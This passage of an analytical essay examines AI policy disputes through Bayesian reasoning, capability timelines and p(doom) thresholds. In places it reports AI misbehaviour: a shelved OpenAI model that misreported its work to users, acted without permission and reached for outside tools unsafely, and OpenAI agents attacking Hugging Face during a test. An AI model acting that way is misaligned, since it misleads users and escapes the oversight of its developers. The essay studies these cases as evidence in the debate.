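Jern and colleagues also worked out when this can happen. They assumed that two people agree on which things affect which, and how strongly, and differ only in their starting beliefs. The evidence must then move both people's beliefs in the same direction, unless they also disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as the players' colors.

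A study of nuclear power comes closer to the dispute about AI. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that ended safely. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns everywhere and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down at all. A contained breakdown would then reassure the supporters and alarm the opponents. People could divide in the same way over the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage.

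A background belief can be wrong even when it makes an inference rational. The supporters' inference is sound only if the safeguards contained the breakdown and would do so again. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger and take more risks. Anyone reassured by the small damage at Hugging Face therefore needs some reason to think it was not due to luck.

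Balanced evidence can make people disagree more. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Both sides became more convinced of their original view. In one of the explanations that Jern and colleagues offer, Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime and 80% likely that most experts believe it doesn't. She also assumes that nine studies in ten reach the right answer when the experts are right, but only half do when the experts are wrong, because researchers lean towards what they already believe. She therefore considers a split result more likely if the experts are wrong, since if they were right, the studies would probably both have found no effect. This makes the split result about 1.8 times as probable if the death penalty works, and Alice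 moves from 80% to 88%. Bob, whose beliefs about the death penalty and the experts are the reverse of Alice's, moves from 20% to 12%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the older studies don't rule out this kind of reasoning. They ran their own experiment to see whether people respond to background beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. The 417 participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two test results that pointed to different classes. The rule implied that one group should become more certain of their first judgment. Of those in this group who first had to choose which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group for whom the results should have made no difference. Those who did not have to choose most often became less certain, although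 the rule still required the opposite. On average, background beliefs moved people in the direction the rule required, but many individuals did not follow it.

So even when two readers could rationally diverge, they may have done so because they weighed the evidence carelessly or with bias. Such divergence may also be less common than public argument suggests. *Contested science*, a study of how people update their beliefs on disputed scientific topics, found that 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their original direction on climate change and 8.76% did so on nanotechnology.

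### What it would take for disagreement to end

A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule on true information, and that this is also common knowledge.

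The chess game shows why it works. Alice learns that Bob, who saw the same board, thinks Smith is probably the weaker player. If she is sure that he reasons as well as she does and started from the same prior, she has to conclude that he knows something she doesn't, perhaps who is playing white. Bob draws the same conclusion about her. Each revises their probability and announces the new one, and they repeat this until their probabilities match. They don't need to tell each other what they know, because each can infer enough of it from the other's probabilities.

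Public debate about AI meets almost none of the theorem's conditions. People start from different priors, so the theorem gives them no reason to converge. They also rarely know one another's probabilities. Most of the September positions were stated as policies or slogans, without numbers, and a listener can't infer from "run as fast as you can" whether the speaker puts the chance of a disaster at 5% or at one in a million.

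The condition about trust may matter most. Under Aumann's conditions, two people can hold completely different private information and still end up agreeing, so Sacks would not need to see what the laboratories saw. He would only need to hear Amodei's probability and be sure that Amodei had reported it honestly and reached it by sound reasoning from a prior they shared. He was not sure, and Burry openly suspected the leading companies of commercial motives. Better access for outside evaluators would help, since it would give people evidence that doesn't depend on believing a chief executive. That may be why people such as Zuckerberg and Dorsey, who opposed a joint slowdown, supported independent evaluation.

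### Two readings of a shelved model

On Monday 28 September, two weeks after the dispute over pacing, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("OpenAI cancels the release of a new AI model"), it was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but did worse on two measures of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

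One person could take OpenAI's decision to cancel the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that voluntary checks work, and another could take it as proof that training does not yield reliable models. These readings are hypothetical, but published reactions come close to each. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit and thought the decision suggested that the company takes its duty to limit harm seriously. He also argued that no private company should be responsible for such a decision, so he did not consider voluntary checks sufficient. An OpenAI spokesperson said that safe development begins with companies' own actions, but gave governments an important role in setting standards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* came closer to the second reading. It described a growing difficulty in making models that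 can complete hard tasks and also stay within clear limits, but did not conclude that training cannot achieve both.

Both readings can be true. Training went wrong, and OpenAI's tests caught the resulting problem. Someone could accept both and still not know whether companies can be left to check themselves, which is the question that matters for a law. A decision about public release is also weak evidence about accidents during development. Two earlier measures are more directly relevant to those accidents. OpenAI used its two-week pause in August to strengthen its safeguards, and for GPT-6 Astra it introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before OpenAI's own staff used it.

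The claim that companies' own checks reliably keep unfit models from the public is narrower and easier to test, but the same evidence can still lead two careful readers to change their minds about it in opposite directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reliable checks catch 90% of unfit models, that poor checks catch 30%, and that the public record contains exactly one shelved model. Whether that record makes a reader more or less confident in the checks depends on how many unfit models the reader believes there have been.

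| | Reader who believes there was one unfit model | Reader who believes there were two |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly one shelving if checks are reliable | 90% | 18% |
| Probability of exactly one shelving if checks are poor | 30% | 42% |
| Likelihood ratio for "checks are reliable" | 3 | 3/7 |
| Belief that checks are reliable, starting from 50% | 75% | 30% |

The reader who believes two models were unfit thinks reliable checks would probably have caught both, so a single shelving suggests that the other model got through. These readers therefore disagree about how many models already on the market would have failed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Outside evaluators could try to find out by running the same tests on released models. But the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, didn't say which two evaluations the model had failed, as the Free Press Journal's *'More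 Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out. Companies may also have shelved other models quietly, which would make the record look worse than it is.

Motives affect the likelihood ratio too. OpenAI decided to shelve the model after a summer of incidents and only weeks after Altman had endorsed pacing, so even a company with poor checks might have wanted to be seen holding a model back. That makes the decision weaker evidence of good checks. But the announcement came the day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has launched products in the past. The worse the timing was for business, the harder it is to explain the decision as publicity. *What people learn from punishment*, a series of experiments on how people judge authorities, similarly found that rational observers who watch an authority punish somebody can interpret that choice differently, depending on what they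 already believe about the act and the authority's motives.

The claim about training depends on a different background belief. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model has to stay within its limits but also keep working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent but worse at staying within its limits. Someone who thinks this is a matter of finding the right balance would expect sound training methods to produce an occasional bad version, so they would barely count the failure against training. Someone who thinks persistence usually comes at the expense of restraint would expect the problem to return with each more capable model. OpenAI expects its future models to be more capable still, and if one proved both more persistent and better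 behaved on the same tests, that would favor the first view.

### Asking about the opposite result

Each side should estimate how probable the evidence would be if its own view were wrong. People usually ask only whether the evidence fits their view, and almost anything can be made to fit. Someone who cites the shelving in favor of voluntary checks should estimate how often a company with poor checks would have done the same under similar public pressure. Someone who cites it against present training methods should estimate how often good methods would produce one bad model. If the evidence is about as probable whether the view is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence should be left out of the argument.

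If a person follows Bayes' rule and one outcome would raise their belief in a claim, the opposite outcome must lower it. Suppose they give the claim a 10% probability and expect some event with a probability of 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 and their probability for the claim rises to 25%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or 1/2, and their probability falls to about 5.3%. The event has a 24% chance of happening overall, and the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the original 10%. The weighted average always equals the starting probability, so the person can't expect the evidence to raise their belief on average.

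The two shifts can differ in size. If the same event had only a 6% chance of happening when the claim is true and a 2% chance when it is false, seeing it would still raise the person's estimate to 25%, but not seeing it would lower the estimate only to about 9.6%. Major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds, so a reader can reasonably treat the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as important and an ordinary release as almost uninformative.

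In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst uses the point about averages to argue that background beliefs can explain why two people moved apart after seeing the same evidence, but not how a person could rationally predict beforehand which way their own opinion would go. Dorst thinks even predictable polarization can be rational, but he has to reject standard Bayesian assumptions to defend that view.

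If a person would become more confident whatever happened, no background belief can make their reasoning consistent with Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues call this "inevitable belief reinforcement" and give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

Someone makes the gambler's mistake if they take the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that voluntary checks work, but would have taken its release as proof that the model had passed them. A critic makes the same mistake if they take the failed tests as proof that training is unreliable, but would have taken good results as proof that the model had learned to cheat. The critic may be right that models can fool tests, in which case a good result should have changed the critic's view very little, but it could not have strengthened that view.

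## Testing whether timelines drive the dispute

Someone who expects AI to make human labor obsolete within a few years will propose policies that baffle someone who expects it to add half a percentage point to economic growth. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* makes this point and puts timelines first among the unstated factual questions behind disputes over AI policy. But two people can have very different timelines and still disagree about policy for some other reason. One way to test whether timelines explain the disagreement is to substitute one person's timeline into the other's argument, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the argument still supports the same policy.

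### One chart, several timelines

People with different timelines often cite the same data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

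METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR repeated the analysis with more tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and found a doubling time of 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at about four months. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours two years later. Anthropic writes that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks.

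The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The table shows when a model would reach a 50% horizon of 160 hours, or one working month, if growth continued steadily from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | One-month tasks come into range |
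|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 12 hours | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 12 hours | 196 days | February 2028 |
| 5 hours (low end) | 131 days | November 2027 |
| 66 hours (high end) | 131 days | July 2026 |

Changing the starting year moves the date by up to 13 months, and the uncertainty about a single model moves it by 16. The date in the last row has already passed, but METR can't rule that row out because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January, it had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

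Every row also assumes that growth continues. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens out, looks much the same. If the curve is an S-curve, small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. The measurements so far fit an imminent slowdown almost as well as they fit years of continued growth, so a person's forecast depends mostly on what they believed before seeing the data.

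The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believes growth will slow. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he compares the extrapolation to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. He names shortages of energy and chips among the possible limits. Anthropic names both too, and adds that good research judgment may not come from scaling up today's methods. But it thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it can measure has leveled off yet. Marcus and Anthropic therefore agree on much of what could stop the trend but disagree about how likely it is to stop.

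Marcus also objects to the 50% bar, since a tool that fails half the time isn't reliable. How much this changes a timeline depends on whether horizons at higher reliability grow as fast as the 50% horizon. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and both double every four months. Requiring 80% reliability then delays a forecast by about nine months. METR finds that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same at higher reliability levels, but it hasn't measured a 99% horizon. If that horizon grows more slowly, the delay from requiring 99% will keep getting longer.

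His other main objection is that nearly all the tasks are software tasks, and METR largely agrees. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work because a computer can score them and they require no knowledge of a particular workplace. It expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the tasks are so artificial, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

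### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, uses METR's data in its own model to forecast the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the change came from the group's switch to METR's revised measurements, which use a different set of tasks. In its next update, the group reported slightly shorter timelines again.

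This forecast covers only programming. A company could stop needing human programmers long before AI outperformed the best lawyers, managers and teachers, so someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI decades later without contradiction.

### When a different timeline means a different policy

Suppose a legislature can pass a law on very capable AI now or wait a few years. A law passed now would fit badly because nobody knows exactly what it will have to govern, and the poor fit would do 4 units of harm. A later law would fit well, but if the AI arrived before it, the delay would do 20 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 20 times the probability that the AI arrives first. Acting now does less expected harm when that probability exceeds 4/20, or 20%, which is called the policy's threshold probability.

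A reader who puts the probability at 60% expects a loss of 12 from waiting and wants a law now, while a reader who puts it at 10% expects a loss of 2 and would rather wait. They agree about the size of every loss, so only their timelines divide them. A third reader, at 30%, is closer to the second but sides with the first. Whether the threshold lies between two people's timelines therefore matters more than how far apart those timelines are.

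A median date alone doesn't show which side of the threshold someone is on. If a later law could take effect in 2030, someone whose median is 2045 might still see a 25% chance that the AI arrives before the law, and that person should support acting now. A better question is how likely the AI is to arrive before a later law could take effect. The answer depends partly on how fast the legislature works, so two people with identical views about AI could still disagree.

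Estimates of harm can matter as much as the timeline. If an early law would prevent only half the harm of being late, the threshold rises to 40%. If instead the ill-fitting rules would do 14 units of harm rather than 4, the threshold rises to 70% and the first two readers would both wait. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, argues that people who favor precaution often fail to count the value of the innovations it delays. Somebody who agrees with him would expect more harm from acting now, and might oppose an early law despite a short timeline.

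You run the swap test by writing out both arguments, replacing only the timeline in one with the timeline from the other, and checking whether its policy still follows. You then do the same with the other argument. A premise is a crux for someone if changing it would change their conclusion, and a timeline can be a crux for one side only.

The dispute between Amodei and Huang seems to be such a case. If Huang accepted Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, he could still oppose a speed limit, because he believes that enough testing keeps fast companies safe. If Amodei thought such a swarm was 15 years away, he would have much less reason to want a law now, because there would be time for more safety research and a better-informed law. So the dispute might end if Amodei changed his timeline, but probably not if only Huang did.

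### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two texts from April 2025 have become the standard examples of opposed timelines. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that a detailed scenario can be useful even if that particular sequence of events is unlikely.

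The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented a contrasting view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

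Their policies differ too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand harm through measures such as early warning systems and better defenses. They reject nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They acknowledge that compromise between the two is difficult. Freely available models might strengthen resilience if AI is a normal technology, but they might make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Restricting AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many applications vulnerable to the same flaws. Some measures, such as greater transparency, suit both views. The two groups later wrote a joint essay about their common ground.

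Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if developers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit. Their policy would therefore stay the same if they accepted the rapid progress described in "AI 2027." They made the same point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after some readers, disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, became more sympathetic to their view. They wrote that readers should not accept their view because of a weak model or reject it because of a breakthrough.

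So we have to separate the timeline for AI's capability from the timeline for its effects. If Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that very capable AI would change the world within months of its invention, their economic argument would fail, because it relies on slow adoption, but part of their safety argument would survive. They explain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, so on misuse they rely on defenders being able to keep up with attackers. They also think people can keep control of AI without a scientific breakthrough. They would have to give up at least one of these beliefs, as well as their timeline, to have a strong reason to support drastic intervention.

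In the opposite swap, "AI 2027" assumes that decades pass between a capability and its effects. It would then give less reason for emergency measures, provided that AI is dangerous only once people put it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that most of the risk arises at that stage, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The damage was small, so the attack doesn't refute their claim about most of the risk, but it does show that slow adoption offers no protection against an AI that escapes from its developer.

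Evidence from November 2026 bears on both timelines. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). Sacks had said in September that he could not see what the laboratories saw. METR's report gives people in his position an outside opinion, but they still have to trust METR's judgment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

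Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that progress was several months ahead of "AI 2027". He wrote that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to reach almost the opposite conclusion. He found that the tasks AI could complete in real research were much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than "AI 2027" or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

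Both could be right, because METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check and Naam looked at messier work. METR says its index may overstate real improvement for this reason. Naam's findings favor a slower timeline for AI's effects, especially since AI companies should be among the quickest to adopt their own products. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so he couldn't check whether its speed-up extends to messier work.

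### Chip export controls after DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones even though the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the government should tighten them. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI for a time. He thought this lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

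Amodei gives an explicit timeline, which makes even a short delay valuable because it would fall in the years he considers decisive. His opponents usually leave their timeline unstated. Anyone who treats R1 as proof that the controls failed assumes they had to stop China from catching up, or at least delay it for a long time. That standard is sensible if nothing decisive will happen soon, because rivals will then have many years to make better chips or learn to manage with fewer.

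If Amodei thought the decisive years were two decades away, his argument would be much weaker, because a delay of a year or two now would achieve little. A critic who accepted Amodei's dates might agree that even a short lead is worth protecting. But a critic who thinks the controls did not slow DeepSeek at all would oppose them on any timeline, because that critic disagrees with Amodei about a causal premise, namely whether the controls cause any delay.

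By late 2026, the period Amodei had named was under way. In November, he still cited the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason not to pause. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had advised policymakers to reject nonproliferation, in which they included export controls. In their 2026 essay, they called the controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They still doubted that controls could keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, because rival states can match the best models within months. If nonproliferation can gain only a few months, they argued, governments should use that time to build resilience.

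Amodei could accept that estimate and still value the controls more highly than they do. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, a three-month lead now represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before, although the advantage shrinks if Chinese developers have sped up too. Whether that lead justifies a trade restriction then depends mainly on whether it comes at a decisive time, so the timeline may well be a crux for these two positions.

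The journalist Derek Thompson linked chip policy to the broader disagreement over whether AI is normal. He could understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and restricting what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into either position, since they consider AI normal but have no strong objection to the chip controls. It is therefore better to look at the timeline in a person's argument than at their general view of AI.

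### Where the swap test fails

The test can mislead if the two sides use the same word for different things. Second Thoughts notes that Sam Altman said he was excited about AGI in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expected progress toward AGI to take decades. They defined it as a general system that can automate most economically valuable tasks, and they expected that set of tasks to change as people moved into new kinds of work. Altman may have been using a much less demanding definition. If so, putting his date into their argument would produce a prediction that neither side had made.

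Setting a low enough bar for AGI can make a short timeline almost trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but AI could pass such exams without being able to do the jobs of the people who set them. Some people argue that AGI already exists. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that such claims confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world. Two people could therefore agree about everything today's models can do, while one dates AGI to the past and the other to the distant future.

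Both sides can avoid this problem by dropping the term and naming the capability that matters for the policy. That might be the ability of a swarm to take over the internet for Amodei's law, or the ability to do most office work more cheaply than people for a policy on unemployment. Each side can then estimate the probability that AI will have that capability by an agreed date.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own view and that of "AI 2027" as coherent worldviews whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another, and they warn that mixing the two can produce inconsistencies. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in two years probably also has different beliefs about how institutions adapt than someone who expects slower change. Swapping the timelines is still useful if the analyst writes down every other premise that would have to change. If the list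 is long, the timeline is only one part of a larger disagreement, and the two sides may still disagree about policy after settling it.

The test also finds nothing when both sides share a timeline, and a short timeline can support either racing or pausing. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. He wanted the United States and its allies to race ahead and then negotiate from strength, because he thought any agreement to slow down would collapse once a three-month lead could be decisive. *A Narrow Path*, a policy proposal that Second Thoughts contrasts with his view, warns that a country developing such AI alone could provoke its rivals, and calls for an international oversight system to avert extinction.

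If the two sides swapped timelines, neither would change its policy much. The more urgent AI becomes, the more each side wants to start its own plan immediately. They disagree about whether rival states can trust one another enough to cooperate, and perhaps also about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe even if the right country builds it first.

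## Testing whether the estimated risk of catastrophe drives the dispute

People who share a timeline can still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Many now state that likelihood as a number, called p(doom). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. Whether these differences explain a dispute over a policy depends on how well the policy would work, what its drawbacks are and how bad the catastrophe would be.

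### The threshold probability

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of L. A policy that costs C would remove a share r of the risk. Without the policy, the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The policy is worth adopting when

C + (1 − r)pL < pL, or p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side of the second expression is the threshold probability. Let C be 1, r be 0.2 and L be 100, so that the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the cost of the policy. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% expects the policy to save 4 units for a price of 1 and adopts it. Someone who puts it at 0.12% expects to save 0.024 and rejects it. (These were the median estimates of two opposed groups in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute.)

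If L is 10,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The second person now expects to save 2.4 units, so both adopt the policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of about 170. As with timelines, a difference between two estimates matters only when the threshold lies between them. A commenter on Hanania's article claims that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. That is true if the threshold is 0.05%, but not if it is 5%, which lies between the two estimates.

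If a slowdown would not lower the risk at all, r in the formula is zero, and no estimate of p(doom), however high, is a reason to slow down.

### Getting comparable numbers

The analyst should ask each side what event its probability covers, by what date, and what it assumes about policy. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this accurately, but the summary above the article changes "the next decade" to "this decade", which would leave less than half as much time.

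*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of several sizes. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Human extinction within a decade would count as such a disaster, so it can't be more probable. Hubinger's estimate of the risk therefore conflicts with these forecasts, even though they answer different questions.

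A high risk can look low when it is stated over a short period. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the existential risk that each leading company may create per month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives 1% as an example of the cap. A company that created a 1% risk every month would create a total risk of about 11% over a year and 70% over a decade. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, suggests reducing the risk to a negligible level, such as under 0.001% per century. Spread evenly over the century, that limit is more than a million times stricter than 1% a month.

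The probability must also be conditional on nobody adopting the policy. Another comment on Hanania's article points out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Citing their low estimates as a reason not to regulate would then be circular.

Considering only extinction can leave out most of the harm a policy would prevent. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes this objection to a 2025 RAND study, which ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. To account for several disasters, the analyst can calculate rpL for each and compare the total with C. If the person at 0.12% also saw a 10% chance of a lesser disaster with a loss of 60, and the policy removed a fifth of that risk too, it would prevent about 1.2 units of expected loss and be worth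 adopting.

The size of the loss depends on how people value each life and whether they count future people. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The judge Richard Posner had valued each life at $50,000 in such a disaster, which comes to $300 trillion for six billion people. A more standard value of $5 million per life makes the loss a hundred times larger and lowers the threshold by the same factor. Adding $129,000 for each year that future people would have lived lowers the threshold further, by an amount that depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

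### Changing one input at a time

After both sides have given their inputs, the analyst changes one input at a time and looks for the point where each person's choice reverses. The table shows this for the example with a threshold of 5%.

| Input | Starting value | The person at 20% rejects the policy if | The person at 0.12% adopts it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 20% or 0.12% | p falls below 5% | p rises above 5% |
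| Cost, C | 1 | C rises above 4 | C falls below 0.024 |
| Share of risk removed, r | 20% | r falls below 5% | No value is high enough |
| Loss, L | 100 | L falls below 25 | L rises above about 4,170 |

The person at 20% would change sides if they learned that the policy removes only 4% of the risk. The person at 0.12% would not change sides whatever the evidence about effectiveness, because even a policy that removed the whole risk would have a threshold of 1%. Effectiveness is therefore a crux only for the person at 20%.

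In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) does something similar with a more realistic model. He starts from a 1% chance of extinction over about a decade and assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, values each American life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the risk lowers this to 8.3%, and so does halving the value of a life. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9%. None of the changes in his main comparison brings it below 5%.

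Larger changes do reverse the conclusion. At a risk of 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones's condition for zero spending implies a risk threshold of roughly 0.3%, so someone who put the risk over that decade at 0.12% would also spend nothing. If that person counted one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the loss in Jones's model, the threshold would fall to about 0.1% and some spending would be worthwhile.

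Sometimes a dispute depends on an assumption that neither side has mentioned. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked what chance of immediate extinction a government should accept in exchange for AI that would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year. Their answer depends heavily on θ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the acceptable risk is about 45%. At θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, each doubling adds about 30% less than the one before, and the acceptable risk is 0.28%. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 20% would both build the AI if they assumed θ = 1, and both refuse if they assumed θ = 1.5. If one assumed θ = 1 and the other θ = 1.5, agreeing on a risk between 1% and 20% would not settle their dispute.

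Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. In the table's example, neither a tenfold larger loss nor a policy at a fifth of the cost would be enough to persuade the person who puts the risk at 0.12%. Both changes together would, because they lower the threshold to 0.1%. Jones therefore also varied his main inputs together in 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%. Those shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they measure how robust his conclusion is within the model, not the probability that it is right.

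The test also applies to Amodei and Huang. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay from autumn 2026, attributes to Amodei an estimate of 10–25% for the risk of catastrophe. Huang could accept 25%, as he could accept Amodei's timeline, and still oppose a speed limit, since r is zero if speed does not make AI less safe. But he would have to explain what causes so large a risk if careful testing keeps fast companies safe. If Amodei accepted Huang's estimate of zero, his choice would depend on whether preventing the botnet alone outweighed the drawbacks of a limit.

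### Combining risk with timelines

The probability of an AI catastrophe by a given date depends partly on when sufficiently capable AI arrives. It is roughly the chance that such AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who puts these chances at 80% and 5% gets a risk of 4%, and so does someone who puts them at 10% and 40%. The first person expects AI soon and thinks it will probably be safe, while the second thinks it is far off but very dangerous, which may leave decades for safety research. In the grid below, "risk" means only the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, which keeps it separate from the timeline.

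| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
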